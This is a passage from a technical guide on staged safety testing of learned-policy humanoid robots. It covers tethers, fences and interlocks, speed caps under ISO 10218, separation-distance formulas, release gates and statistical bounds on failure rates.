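Nobody has established the cause. heise thought it was probably an error in the code. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated a suggestion that the robot, tethered by its head, had sensed a fall and tried to correct it. The article also said someone might have run a program that didn't work as expected. New Atlas had asked Unitree for an explanation but had not yet received one.

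The second video appeared in July, and this time the robot's owner gave a cause. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes an H1 that thrashed on a crane until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing technicians. Cix Liv of REK, a robot-fighting company, posted the video and blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Nobody had independently verified the video, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) also covers the incident, but its summary is again AI-generated, so it adds little confirmation.

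Liv's explanation is plausible. When the bin robot tips forward on the floor, the policy presses the toes down and the floor pushes the body back. In the air, the same command only swings the foot. The robot also hangs like a pendulum, and with its centre of mass 1.5 metres below the hook, it swings back and forth once about every 2.5 seconds. A policy trained only on the floor has never received sensor readings like these, and its corrections may make the swinging worse.

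When Dong and colleagues suspended a real G1 from a rope, conventional policies reacted to the rope's normal swinging as if it were instability, and their emergency corrections caused violent oscillations. The researchers avoided this by training a policy with a simulated rope, modelled as a damped spring whose force increased during training. In simulated suspension tests, their measure of jerky commands averaged 0.38 for this policy and 4.52 for one trained without that force. On the real robot, only the policy trained with the simulated rope completed a full sequence of being lifted, working in the air and landing.

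Liv's explanation may not apply to the May incident. If Boing Boing's account is right, that robot stopped moving when it was lifted clear, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Most robots don't need to work in mid-air, so a simpler precaution is to stop the policy from starting there. The bin robot's firmware could start the policy only once the robot's feet carry nearly all its weight. This would help only at start-up, so the software would also need to respond safely if someone lifted the robot later.

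### Taking the line off

Teams often remove the tether when they judge that the robot no longer needs it. *SLIM* reports removing the robot's leash once the policy "became more reliable", but gives no threshold. A firm could count the hours the robot has walked without the tether going taut, which would at least give others a record to check.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots, showed how much can change when robots work without a tether. At the 2013 trials, tethers caught the robots that fell. Teams also did almost all their own testing with a crane, hoist or tether, according to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*. At the 2015 finals, which had no tethers, most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up, according to Atkeson, Babu and colleagues in *What Happened at the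 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*

Three teams had software bugs that caused falls or other problems, despite extensive testing in simulation and with real robots on replicas of the course. The authors' own team also had to adjust several settings that had worked well at home, and they suspect the cause was running the robot on a battery for the first time. A robot on a hoist often has a power cable too, so engineers should repeat some earlier tests on battery power before they trust the results.

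### Fences, interlocks and remote stops

Once the tether is off, staff have to rely on distance for protection. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a G1 kicked and hurt an engineer during a test in December 2025. A fence between them would have prevented the injury.

A fence around a humanoid has to stand well back, because a falling robot has far more energy than a walking one. A 70-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre per second has 35 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass falls 0.9 metres, gravity adds about 620 joules. The robot may also stagger for a step or two before it falls, so the enclosure should allow for its full height plus those steps.

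An interlock is a switch on the enclosure door that opens a safety circuit when the door opens. The safety controller then stops the robot, whatever the policy outputs. Closing the door shouldn't restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A person outside who can clearly see the whole enclosure should have to press a separate reset button first.

It is better to keep the door locked until a walking humanoid has come to rest in a posture it can hold without power. If the door switch simply cut the power, a robot that was still walking would collapse just as someone came in. The lock needs a manual release on the inside so that no one gets trapped.

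A remote stop lets staff stop the robot from outside the fence. It usually works by radio, so it should also stop the robot if the signal disappears. The *SLIM* robot's software stopped it automatically when the controlling computer froze or the network failed. AgiBot repeatedly reminds users to check that the emergency stop is fully charged, since a flat battery could keep it from working.

People also climb over or cross barriers. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory, in 1981. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it and accidentally started the arm, which crushed him. His colleagues couldn't help because they didn't know how to turn the robot off. In 1984, an American worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back of the robot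 crushed him. He had apparently thought that side was safe.

Staff may have to go inside the barrier often if a humanoid falls often, because some humanoids can't get up alone. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* doesn't allow a robot with a gripper or dexterous hands to stand up from lying down, because this could damage the hands. If the bin robot falls five times a day and a technician has to lift it each time, the technician goes in 25 times in a five-day week. Engineers should log these entries as well as the falls, because technicians are the people most exposed to the robot at this stage.

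### What long runs find

Behind a barrier, a robot can run all day without anyone standing beside it, which matters most when falls are rare. If a robot falls once every 300 hours on average and runs for eight hours a day, engineers will wait an average of more than five weeks for a fall. Twelve such robots running day and night would produce one about every 25 hours, and engineers could look for the cause of each fall in its log.

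Long runs also reveal errors that build up slowly, such as the drift of Shehata's dancing G1. In a warehouse, a similar drift could make the bin robot miss a shelf by a few centimetres. The robot may correct the drift whenever it recognises a landmark, so engineers need to check whether the error keeps growing over a full shift.

Problems caused by wear and heat also take time to appear. Atkeson and colleagues' Atlas, a two-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics, had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days". Its forearm motors overheated and shut down, and both forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team regretted relying on two-handed methods of using a drill, which worked well until one arm failed. With the bin robot behind the fence, engineers could disable a hand motor and see whether the robot puts the bin down or drops it.

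Trials of fall recovery also need space and repeated attempts. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes training a G1 to soften its impact and stand up again, first on flat ground and then on uneven terrain, with 7.5 seconds for each recovery. A robot that gets up within that time may still have swept an arm across the floor at ankle height. Filming the whole recovery would show such movements, which a count of successful attempts leaves out.

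Behind a barrier, engineers can also trigger a stop at every stage of a task to find the moments when stopping fails. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart and puts it down in another area. A separate fallback policy can take over and steer the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set posture. The policy was trained to reach that stance from many starting positions, but without considering nearby objects. If it takes over while the robot's hands are inside the cart, the robot might stay balanced but still hit the cart.

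### Spot's test fleet

In 2024, Boston Dynamics added a learned walking policy to Spot, its four-legged robot, and it has described how it tested the policy before giving it to customers. Spot's earlier controller compared dozens of possible step patterns in less than a millisecond and chose the best. With that controller, Spot typically went hundreds of hours between falls, but the controller needed a lot of computing power, and fixing one kind of fall could cause others. The new policy took over the part that was hardest to program, while a conventional controller still did the rest.

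The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations, with varied stairs, terrain and friction. It then tested the policy in many parallel simulations of increasingly difficult scenarios. For example, engineers made the floor more slippery to find the lowest friction at which Spot could still walk reliably. They also checked that the policy did no worse than the old controller in hundreds of other scenarios that the old controller handled well.

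Next, the company ran the policy on a fleet of Spots that it keeps for testing. These robots run day and night, for a total of more than 2,000 hours a week, which would take at least twelve robots. They walk indoors and outdoors, on stairs and different floors, and in simulated weather. Software tracks their performance on a dashboard, and engineers review the logs.

When engineers could reproduce a robot's fall in simulation, they added it to the scenarios used for training or evaluation, then retrained the policy. Boston Dynamics released the policy after thousands of hours of simulated and real running.

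This process makes good use of a fall only when a simulator can reproduce it. The falls that it can't reproduce may be the most informative, because they reveal errors in the simulator. Engineers also need to keep some of the rebuilt falls out of training to tell whether the policy can handle slippery stairs in general or only the ones it practised on.

Boston Dynamics reports that the new policy made Spot less likely to fall, but it gives no figures. If Spot fell once every 300 hours, the fleet would have about seven falls in a week when it operated for a total of 2,000 hours. Engineers would then have regular falls to study, but they might need much longer to show that Spot falls less often with one policy than with another.

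The company doesn't say how it keeps people away from these robots. A humanoid fleet would probably need stricter separation, because its taller robots have further to fall. The fleet would also cost more to run if each fall broke a hand or needed a technician.

### What a barrier leaves untested

Trials behind a barrier don't test any hazard that arises only when a person is present. The bin robot could run for 10,000 hours behind a fence without having to detect anyone, so those hours could not be used to estimate how often it fails to detect people. Mannequins and virtual people can fill only part of this gap.

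At a trade show in May 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, listed seven problems to solve before humanoids could leave their work cells (Tech Briefs, 2025). The list included handling faults and controlling the payload, and engineers can do much of that work behind a fence. It also included detecting people and interacting with them, which engineers eventually have to test with people.

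Wise also explained why humanoids can't use the same safety method as the wheeled robots that already share floors with workers. Those robots keep their distance and stop when someone comes too close. A humanoid has to touch things to do its job, so it can't stop for every nearby object. Behind a fence, the robot is allowed to touch anything within reach, so fenced trials give it no practice at telling a worker's hand from the bin they are both reaching for.

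A robot can do well in fenced trials by behaving in ways that would be dangerous near people. Suppose one version of the bin robot's policy recovers from a stumble by taking a fast step 0.6 metres to the side, while another sinks into a crouch and sometimes falls. The first will fall less often behind the fence, but its sideways step could knock over someone nearby. To compare the two fairly, engineers also need to record how far and how fast the robot's feet and arms move during each recovery.

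## Does running the robot slowly make a trial safer?

Makers often cap a robot's speed during its first period of real work outside its enclosure. A slower robot hits less hard, stops in less space and gives people more time to move away. But it can still fall over, and its policy may work less well at speeds that were rare in training.

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. If the bin robot weighs 70 kilograms, slowing it from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its kinetic energy from 35 joules to about 2.

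The force of a collision falls less steeply. If we treat the robot and a person's chest as two masses with a spring between them, the peak force is

F = v√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Here v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the chest, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the chest. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a chest mass of 40 kilograms, the bin robot would hit with about 800 newtons at 1 metre per second and about 200 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. Engineers can also start from the force that a body part can take and calculate the robot's highest permissible speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains.

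Low speed also gives people more time to react. If an engineer takes 0.7 seconds to press the emergency stop, the robot travels 0.7 metres in that time at full speed, but less than 0.2 metres at quarter speed.

### The 250 mm/s limit

Factory robot arms usually work behind a fence, but someone may have to go inside to teach an arm a new movement. That person switches the arm to a manual mode, in which it moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, so an arm half a metre away needs at least two seconds to reach them. They also hold a switch that stops the arm if they let go or squeeze hard.

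The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, keeps the limit. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, "reduced speed" is now a mandatory safety function, and its limit "shall be no greater than 250 mm/s", so engineers can choose a lower one. By default, the function must reach performance level d, which means it fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average.

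Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared this edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition and found that it separates reduced speed from "monitored speed", a safety function that checks the robot's speed against a specified limit. It also includes an optional high-speed manual mode, which engineers may use to check a program but not for production. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview from before the standard was published, two of the company's safety specialists welcomed a clarification that most robots need safe speed monitoring in the reduced-speed manual mode. The exceptions are small, weak robots.

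A firm that caps its humanoid at 250 millimetres per second in a pilot is using a limit from a different situation, because the robot works automatically and the people nearby aren't holding a switch that can stop it. The speed of a walking robot also depends on which part the engineers measure. If each foot is in the air for 40 per cent of the time, it has to move 2.5 times as fast as the body, on average, while it swings. When the bin robot's body moves at 0.25 metres per second, its swinging foot therefore averages more than 0.6 metres per second.

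### How much room the robot needs

ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of the standard that covers complete robot applications, includes a formula for the distance to keep between a person and a moving robot. Hartmann and colleagues note that it came from an earlier technical specification and now stands in a binding annex. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out its terms, which add up to

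S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts for a time T_r and brakes for a time T_s.
- S_r = v_rT_r is how far the robot travels, at speed v_r, before it begins to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking. With a steady deceleration a, this is v_r²/2a, and T_s is v_r/a.
- C is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or other body part can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
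- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks towards the bin robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the last three terms come to 0.2 metres. At 1 metre per second, it takes 0.5 seconds to brake, so the formula gives

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0²/(2 × 2) + 0.2 = 1.51 metres

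At 0.25 metres per second, the answer is about 0.60 metres. The table shows where the distance comes from, in centimetres.

| Robot's speed | Person's walk | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 36 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.50 m/s | 56 | 5 | 6.3 | 20 | 87 |
| 0.75 m/s | 76 | 7.5 | 14 | 20 | 118 |
| 1.00 m/s | 96 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 151 |

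The person covers most of the distance at every robot speed. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, so the person has less time to keep walking towards it.

The result therefore depends heavily on how fast engineers expect people to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumed that people would move at 0.8 metres per second around a small arm because the workspace was small. If the arm brakes steadily, those figures give a distance of about 35 centimetres. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second would add another 18 centimetres.

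The braking figure is the least reliable one for a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The best engineers can do is treat the longest time they have measured as an upper bound.

In the earlier mannequin example, the bin robot travelled 0.8 metres after the stop command. If it slowed steadily from 1 metre per second, it took 1.6 seconds to stop, and the formula gives 3.8 metres instead of 1.5. Walking slowly may not shorten the stop much either, because the robot still has to put its foot down and settle. If that takes 0.6 seconds even at 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs about 1.4 metres, not 0.60.

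The inputs can also get worse during the pilot. If wear weakened the bin robot's braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, it would need 1.86 metres at full speed instead of 1.51. A firm that measures stopping only on the first day could therefore end up with boundaries that are too close. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls continuous monitoring essential once such systems are deployed.

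### Why slow motion doesn't suit a walking robot

When a robot makes the same movement at half speed, its joints turn half as fast and their accelerations fall to a quarter. The torque needed to speed up an arm therefore also falls to a quarter, but the torque needed to hold up a bin doesn't change, because gravity stays the same.

A walk can't simply be played in slow motion. In the single-mass model of the bin robot, an uncorrected lean grows at the same rate however slowly the robot walks, so it grows about fivefold during a half-second step but about 700-fold during a two-second step. To walk slowly, the robot has to take shorter steps or keep its weight over the standing foot, which is a different movement.

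Slowing the bin robot to 0.25 metres per second removes 33 joules of kinetic energy, but a fall still releases about 620. The slower robot may also fall more often for each bin it delivers. If it falls once every 300 hours at both speeds but takes four times as long over each delivery, it will fall four times as often per bin.

Moving slowly also makes the arm motors produce more heat per trip when the robot carries a load. Carrying a bin for 20 metres takes 20 seconds at full speed and 80 at quarter speed. The arm motors hold the same weight for four times as long, so they produce roughly four times as much heat.

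### What happens when learned policies change speed

Most published experiments on speed try to make policies faster, because firms want more work from each robot. Many use imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations of a task. *SAIL* (2025) reached up to 4 times the demonstrated speed in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots. It names two obstacles, the robot's physics and a shift in the situations and actions the policy encounters. To overcome them, the researchers changed how the robot chose and tracked its movements, and made it slow down for complex ones.

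In *SpeedTuning* (2026), researchers trained a second policy to choose a speed for each short stretch of movement, and the robot became more than 2.4 times as fast. The paper reports that multiplying the speed by a constant isn't enough.

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, tested a policy at lower speeds as well. A simulated Unitree G1 with a fixed pelvis picked up a small parcel, turned it 90 degrees and pushed it into a holder with 10 millimetres to spare on each side. A script supplied 297 successful demonstrations, in which the movements after the grasp ran at half to twice normal speed. The learned policy received the speed setting as an input.

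| Speed | Scripted program, successes in 100 trials | Learned policy, successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 100 | 84 |
| 1× | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5× | 99 | 91 |
| 2× | 84 | 53 |
| 2.25× | 80 | 36 |
| 2.5× | 29 | 0 |
| 3× | 0 | 0 |

At half speed, the policy failed 16 times at a task it had completed every time at normal speed, although the demonstrations covered both speeds. Engineers who tested it only at normal speed could easily have assumed that slowing it down would be harmless.

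More data didn't solve the problem at high speed. As the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 100 to 297, success at normal speed rose from 27 to 44 to 100 per cent. At double speed it was 46, 44 and 53 per cent. Two more policies, trained on the same data from different random starting values, succeeded in 70 and 62 per cent of trials at normal speed, and in 36 and 14 per cent at double speed. A speed test on one version of a policy may therefore be a poor guide to the next version, even if only the random starting values have changed.

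The contact forces changed less than the square of the speed. When the scripted program ran at half speed, the typical peak force against the holder fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 newtons, or 13 per cent. At double speed, it rose to 5.7 newtons. Pushing a parcel into a tight space probably takes some force however slowly the robot moves.

These results come from one simulated task in which the robot's pelvis was fixed, so it couldn't fall. I expect a real walking robot to be more sensitive to speed, but the experiment didn't test that.

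Time limits can distort comparisons between slow and fast runs. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) used a benchmark in which a trial fails if it runs too long, so a faster policy can score better just by finishing in time. In a pilot, the bin robot might fail a delivery because it was slow, and engineers need to record a late delivery separately from a dropped bin.

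The same experiment shows why average speed is a poor safety limit. The researchers compared speeding the robot up uniformly to 2.5 times normal speed with their own method at 2.4 times. Their method's peak speed was 24 per cent lower, which for the same moving mass means 42 per cent less kinetic energy at the peak, and its jerk was 52 per cent lower.

For walking robots, developers often make the commanded speed an input to the policy. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a policy with forward speed commands between −2.0 and 5.5 metres per second. The real Spot reached 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the maximum of its default controller. Their policies can use several gaits, including one in which all four feet are off the ground at once.

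A low speed command is safer than slow-motion playback because the policy has learned to balance while following speed commands. But it may have had little practice at very low speeds. Miller and colleagues drew the commands evenly from the whole range, so only about 3 per cent were for forward speeds between 0 and 0.25 metres per second. A firm that plans a slow pilot should probably train the policy more at those speeds.

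### Where the cap should sit

Engineers can limit the speed inside the policy, after it or in the safety controller. They can also use more than one of these.

| Place | What it does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the policy | Asks for a slow walk as part of the input | Nothing, though the gait should suit the speed |
| After the policy | Slows or alters the policy's commands | Limited commands, if the software and sensor readings are correct |
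| In the safety controller | Measures the speed and stops the robot if it is too high | A stop after overspeed, with a known maximum failure rate if the function meets its performance level |

A policy can miss its commanded speed. In simulation, the student policies that Zhao and colleagues trained had an average error of about 0.1 metres per second, so a command of 0.25 could easily produce 0.35. A stumbling robot may briefly move much faster, because it needs a quick step to stay upright.

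A limiter after the policy works well for arms. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested several on an arm in simulation and in the real world. The standard method rearranges the separation formula to find the highest speed allowed at the current distance d:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

In this version, C covers all the allowances. The researchers used a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a C of 0.25 metres. With these values, the arm may move at about 1 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, but it must almost stop when the person is half a metre away.

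With the standard limiter, the arm stayed on its path but averaged only 15 per cent of its planned speed, completing 41 laps of a pick-and-place task in 15,000 simulated seconds. With a second controller, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from the path to avoid the person. Parma and colleagues preferred a design that combined slowing with small detours, and its average path error was 63 per cent lower than the second controller's.

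If this design can't find a safe command, it brakes as hard as it can. Hard braking is sensible for an arm bolted to the ceiling, but it could topple the bin robot in mid-stride. Capping the speed of each leg joint is also risky because it could block a fast step needed to prevent a fall.

The safety controller gives the strongest guarantee because it doesn't depend on the policy, but it needs a reliable speed measurement. A fixed arm's speed can be calculated from its joint angles, while a walking robot has to estimate its speed over the floor, and a slipping foot can make that estimate wrong. The controller also responds by stopping the robot, which causes difficulties on two legs.

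For the bin robot, I would give the policy a speed command of 0.25 metres per second and set the safety controller to act at a higher speed, such as 0.4, so that ordinary variation doesn't keep triggering stops. The separation formula should then use 0.4, because the safety controller enforces that speed. With the original braking figures, the separation distance rises from 0.60 to 0.76 metres, before any allowance for the time needed to detect the overspeed.

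### Raising the speed in steps

A robot can change speed as people come and go. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors two zones around an arm. The arm runs at full speed when both zones are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the outer zone, the arm slows linearly as they get closer.

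The bin robot could use the same kind of ramp, standing still when a person is 0.36 metres away and reaching 1 metre per second when the person is 1.51 metres away. Halfway between those distances, it would move at 0.5 metres per second, below the 0.55 that the formula allows. This works only if the robot slows as commanded. When the person leaves, the speed should rise gradually, because a sudden jump could upset the robot's balance. Parma and colleagues limit how quickly their robot arm speeds up again after a safety event.

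Engineers can raise the speed cap over weeks, perhaps from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 1 metre per second. Before each increase, they should put the robot back behind a barrier and run it at the new speed. They need to measure its stopping time and distance with empty and full bins, triggering the stop at different points in the stride. They can then recalculate the separation distance, move the detection boundaries and repeat the mannequin tests. They should raise the safety controller's limit only after completing these steps.

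According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard for robot arms calls for stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and reach, which is a useful pattern to follow. Testing every combination would take 27 sets of measurements for each kind of stop. The requirement applies to robots without the newer safety functions that limit stopping time or distance, both listed in the standard's contents (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition also requires checks such as checksums on safety settings, which would help a firm show that nobody had raised the speed cap by accident.

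A good record at one speed doesn't establish that the next speed is safe. In the parcel experiment, the scripted program's success rate fell from 84 to 80 per cent between 2 and 2.25 times normal speed, then to 29 per cent at 2.5 times. Engineers who extended the earlier trend would not have predicted the second drop. A walking policy may also change its gait as it speeds up, so thousands of slow steps may include no examples of the gait it will use at the next speed.

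People near the robot also get used to its speed. Someone who has spent a month crossing in front of the bin robot while it walks at 0.25 metres per second may leave the same gap when it starts walking at 0.5, and so have half as long to get across.

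## How much testing is enough to move to the next stage?

Software firms routinely run a pass-or-fail check, or gate, before they release a new version. Robotics has no established equivalent, according to Kim, so each robot firm has to design its own gates. A good gate has criteria that engineers set in advance, a list of hazards that block passage, a named person who can refuse passage, and a way to return the robot to an earlier stage.

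### What goes into a gate

Engineers should set the criteria before the trials begin, because otherwise they can keep testing until they get a good result. Suppose the bin robot has to walk for 300 hours without a fall, but it falls once every 300 hours on average. It has a 37 per cent chance of completing any one attempt. If the team simply starts again after each fall, the chance of at least one clean run in five attempts is 90 per cent. It's reasonable to start again after fixing the cause of a fall, but the failed attempts should stay in the record. *Physical AI* recommends recording every attempted task, including aborted ones.

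Kim's own gate for robots that pick up and place objects requires a policy to meet five criteria. At least 92 per cent of grasps must succeed, the robot may drop no more than 3 per cent of objects, and it may not collide with anything. Its average time per task and rate of missed grasps must also stay close to those of a baseline controller. The NVIDIA model that earned 49 points out of 100 without picking up any objects would fail this gate, which is a good reason not to let high scores elsewhere offset a hazard.

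For the bin robot, a gate for leaving the hoist might look like this:

- **To pass:** 100 hours of walking on battery power without the line going taut, half of them with a full bin.
- **Blocks passage:** any fall that nobody can explain, or any stop command that the robot doesn't complete.
- **Who decides:** the head of test safety, who can refuse whatever date the sales team has promised.
- **If it fails:** back to simulation if the fault appears there, and otherwise to the test bench.
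- **What it covers:** this version of the software, dry floors, and bins of up to 15 kilograms.

The driverless taxi firm Waymo has had some of these arrangements for years. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes performance criteria that the firm sets before it launches new software or expands the conditions in which its cars drive. Serious issues go to a Safety Board, and senior managers are accountable for acting on them.

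A gate also needs more outcomes than pass and fail. In *RoboLineage* (2026), software agents compare a new robot policy with the one it would replace, and recommend deploying it, holding it, rolling back or collecting more data. The recommendation lists the risks that block release and the version to return to, but a human operator has to confirm any deployment or rollback.

Each time Shehata changed the dancing G1's policy, the robot made its first run on a crane and returned to the open floor only after a clean run on the crane. Each new version had one intended change from its parent. The floor, operator and session still varied between versions, so Shehata could judge which change had fixed a problem but not measure the size of its effect.

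### Why the test should differ from the training

A test that repeats the conditions and the score used in training can miss most of a policy's weaknesses. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned program that makes a car perform a J-turn, in which the car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The program sets a command for each of five phases and decides when to switch between them. The most important settings are the reverse speed at which the spin begins and the heading at which the car starts to steer out of it.

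The program learned on dry asphalt from a single starting state. Its training score reflected the car's final heading, any collision and how jerky the movement was. Its reported success rate under those conditions was 90.11 per cent.

The researchers ran 1,152 trials in the driving simulator CARLA, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds, three switching headings, day or night, and three lengths of run afterwards. To complete the manoeuvre, the car had to turn between 170 and 190 degrees while the program was in control. For the manoeuvre to be accepted, the car also had to be barely rotating or sliding for the last half second, so that normal driving could resume. The training score did not include this last requirement.

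The car completed the manoeuvre in 215 trials (18.7 per cent), and the researchers accepted 195 (16.9 per cent). It turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly the program would perform on a road. The trials gave equal weight to every setting, including switching points far from those the program had learned, and half of the twelve combinations of speed and heading never worked. None of the 288 trials with the shortest wait succeeded, most likely because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. Leaving out those 288 trials raises the acceptance rate to 22.6 per cent. But even the best combination of speed and heading reached 56.2 per cent, far below the score under training conditions.

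The change in conditions accounts for nearly all of the drop, but the choice of score changed which settings looked safe. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring the heading after the program had handed back control. By that score, the best combination was the highest reverse speed with the latest switch, which succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time. Under the stricter test, the same combination never succeeded, because the car had typically turned only 158 degrees when the program handed back control and reached 180 by coasting.

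The settings also interacted. A later switch helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6. Similarly, the bin robot might handle a wet floor or a full bin, but not both at once. Its engineers therefore need to test combinations, and to measure things the training reward left out, such as how far an arm swings during a stumble.

Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Shekar and colleagues checked whether starting the search with the extreme settings would reduce the number of trials. Their search needed 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 accepted combinations. It missed some small groups of settings that occasionally worked, which is fairly harmless at a safety gate because engineers would avoid those settings.

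### Choosing where to run real trials

A failed J-turn can roll a real car over, so Shekar and colleagues used the simulation to choose a low reverse speed, about 6 metres per second, at which it predicted that the car could complete the turn without approaching its physical limits. A Mini Cooper fitted with a steering robot then performed two J-turns in an open car park. It turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance, and stayed stable.

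The researchers compared the real measurements with the simulated ones to find out which they could trust.

| Measurement | Real car, two trials | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° and 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak turning rate | 40 and 128° per second | 150° per second |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° and 1.9° | 0.25° |

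The heading change matched well. The researchers also report a match in peak sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going), which was 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. This is weaker evidence, because they calculated the real sideslip from the heading, and any car that turns round while travelling in a straight line must pass through about 90 degrees.

They conclude that the simulated and real turning rates match after adjusting for speed, since the simulated car was moving more than twice as fast. In the runs they used for this comparison, the simulated turning rate peaked at 208 degrees per second. Scaled to the real car's speed, that is about 91 degrees per second, which lies between the two real measurements. But those measurements differ by a factor of three, so two trials aren't enough to establish whether the rates match.

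The simulator produced 3.5 to 11 times the real car's sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of its roll, even though a car that corners harder should roll more. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

The simulator exaggerated sideways acceleration, which makes the choice of test conditions more cautious, but it underestimated roll, which makes the choice less cautious. This weakens the case for using it to find safe conditions, because those conditions were supposed to stay within limits on both. The low speed probably protected the car more than the predicted forces did. For the bin robot, engineers could use simulated foot positions to choose the first real trials once they have checked those positions against the real robot, but they shouldn't rely on simulated impact forces that nobody has checked against measurements.

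### What a clean record proves

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes would be harmless. Failures that could injure someone must be far rarer, and engineers may never see one during testing.

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

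P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

The probability of a clean run of n hours falls to 5 per cent when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. If the true rate λ were above 3/n, such a run would therefore happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

Suppose a firm's robots have worked for 65,000 hours, a total like the one Agility reports for Digit, without a dangerous failure. The failure count is hypothetical. The upper bound would be 3/65,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about one failure every 22,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred robots that each work 2,000 hours a year could still have about nine dangerous failures a year.

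Safety engineers often aim for less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the default limit for an industrial robot's speed-limiting function. To show this from failure-free operation alone, a firm would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet like the one that tests Spot, running 2,000 hours a week, would take 29 years.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Time at 2,000 hours a week |
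|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 week |
| 65,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 months |
| 300,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 29 years |

If one failure occurs in n hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same fleet would need about 46 years to reach the goal.

The same rule works for separate trials. If the bin robot stops for a mannequin 1,000 times out of 1,000, it could still miss up to 0.3 per cent of them. If workers cross its path 50 times a day, that could mean about one miss a week. With small samples, an exact calculation is slightly more accurate than 3/n. *Physical AI* gives the example of 20 successes in a row, which leave a possible failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. Passing Kim's zero-collision requirement in 68 scenarios would still leave a possible collision rate of up to about 4 per cent, even if those scenarios were a fair sample of the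 robot's work.

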